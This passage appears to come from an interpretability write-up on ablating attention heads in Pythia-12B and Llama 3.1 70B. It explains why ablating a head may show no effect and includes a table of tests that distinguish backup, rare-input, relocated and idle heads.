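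The labels also identify groups of heads to ablate together. In Pythia-12B, zeroing the 150 heads with the highest name-copying scores reduced accuracy on a copying task from 100% to 24%, while zeroing 150 randomly chosen other heads had no effect. But in Llama 3.1 70B, zeroing the 154 heads that scored highest for matching nouns to pronouns left accuracy on that task at 98%. Other components may have done the matching, or these heads may have done it earlier in the prompt, since the experimenters zeroed them only at the last token. Like the learning coefficient, MAPS can show what training has built into a head without showing that the model uses it.

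### Telling the explanations apart

Testing on different data is usually easiest and can reveal a specialized head such as 16.25 without a search for substitutes. Earlier checkpoints are useful only if the researcher knows which tokens to examine, because the average loss may not change when a role moves between heads. Scaling a head's output slightly up or down, as Ji and colleagues did, separates most working heads from idle ones. It can still miss a backup head that has not activated, a head whose removal other components fully compensate for, or one of many heads that share a function.

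The idle explanation is the hardest to establish because it predicts that every test will show no effect. It becomes more convincing if the head also writes almost nothing on a wide range of text, even after the researcher ablates heads with similar weights.

| Explanation | Joint ablation with likely substitutes | Ablation on other text | Ablation at earlier checkpoints | Scaling the output slightly |
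|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired or backed up | More damage than the separate ablations add up to | Damage may stay small | No fixed prediction | Usually some effect, but none for a dormant backup |
| Works on rare inputs | No extra damage | Clear damage on the right text | No fixed prediction | Effect on the right text |
| Role has moved | No extra damage when the new head is also gone | No damage on text that needs the old role | Clear damage on text that needs the old role | No effect on text that needs the old role |
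| Idle | No extra damage | No damage | No damage | No effect |
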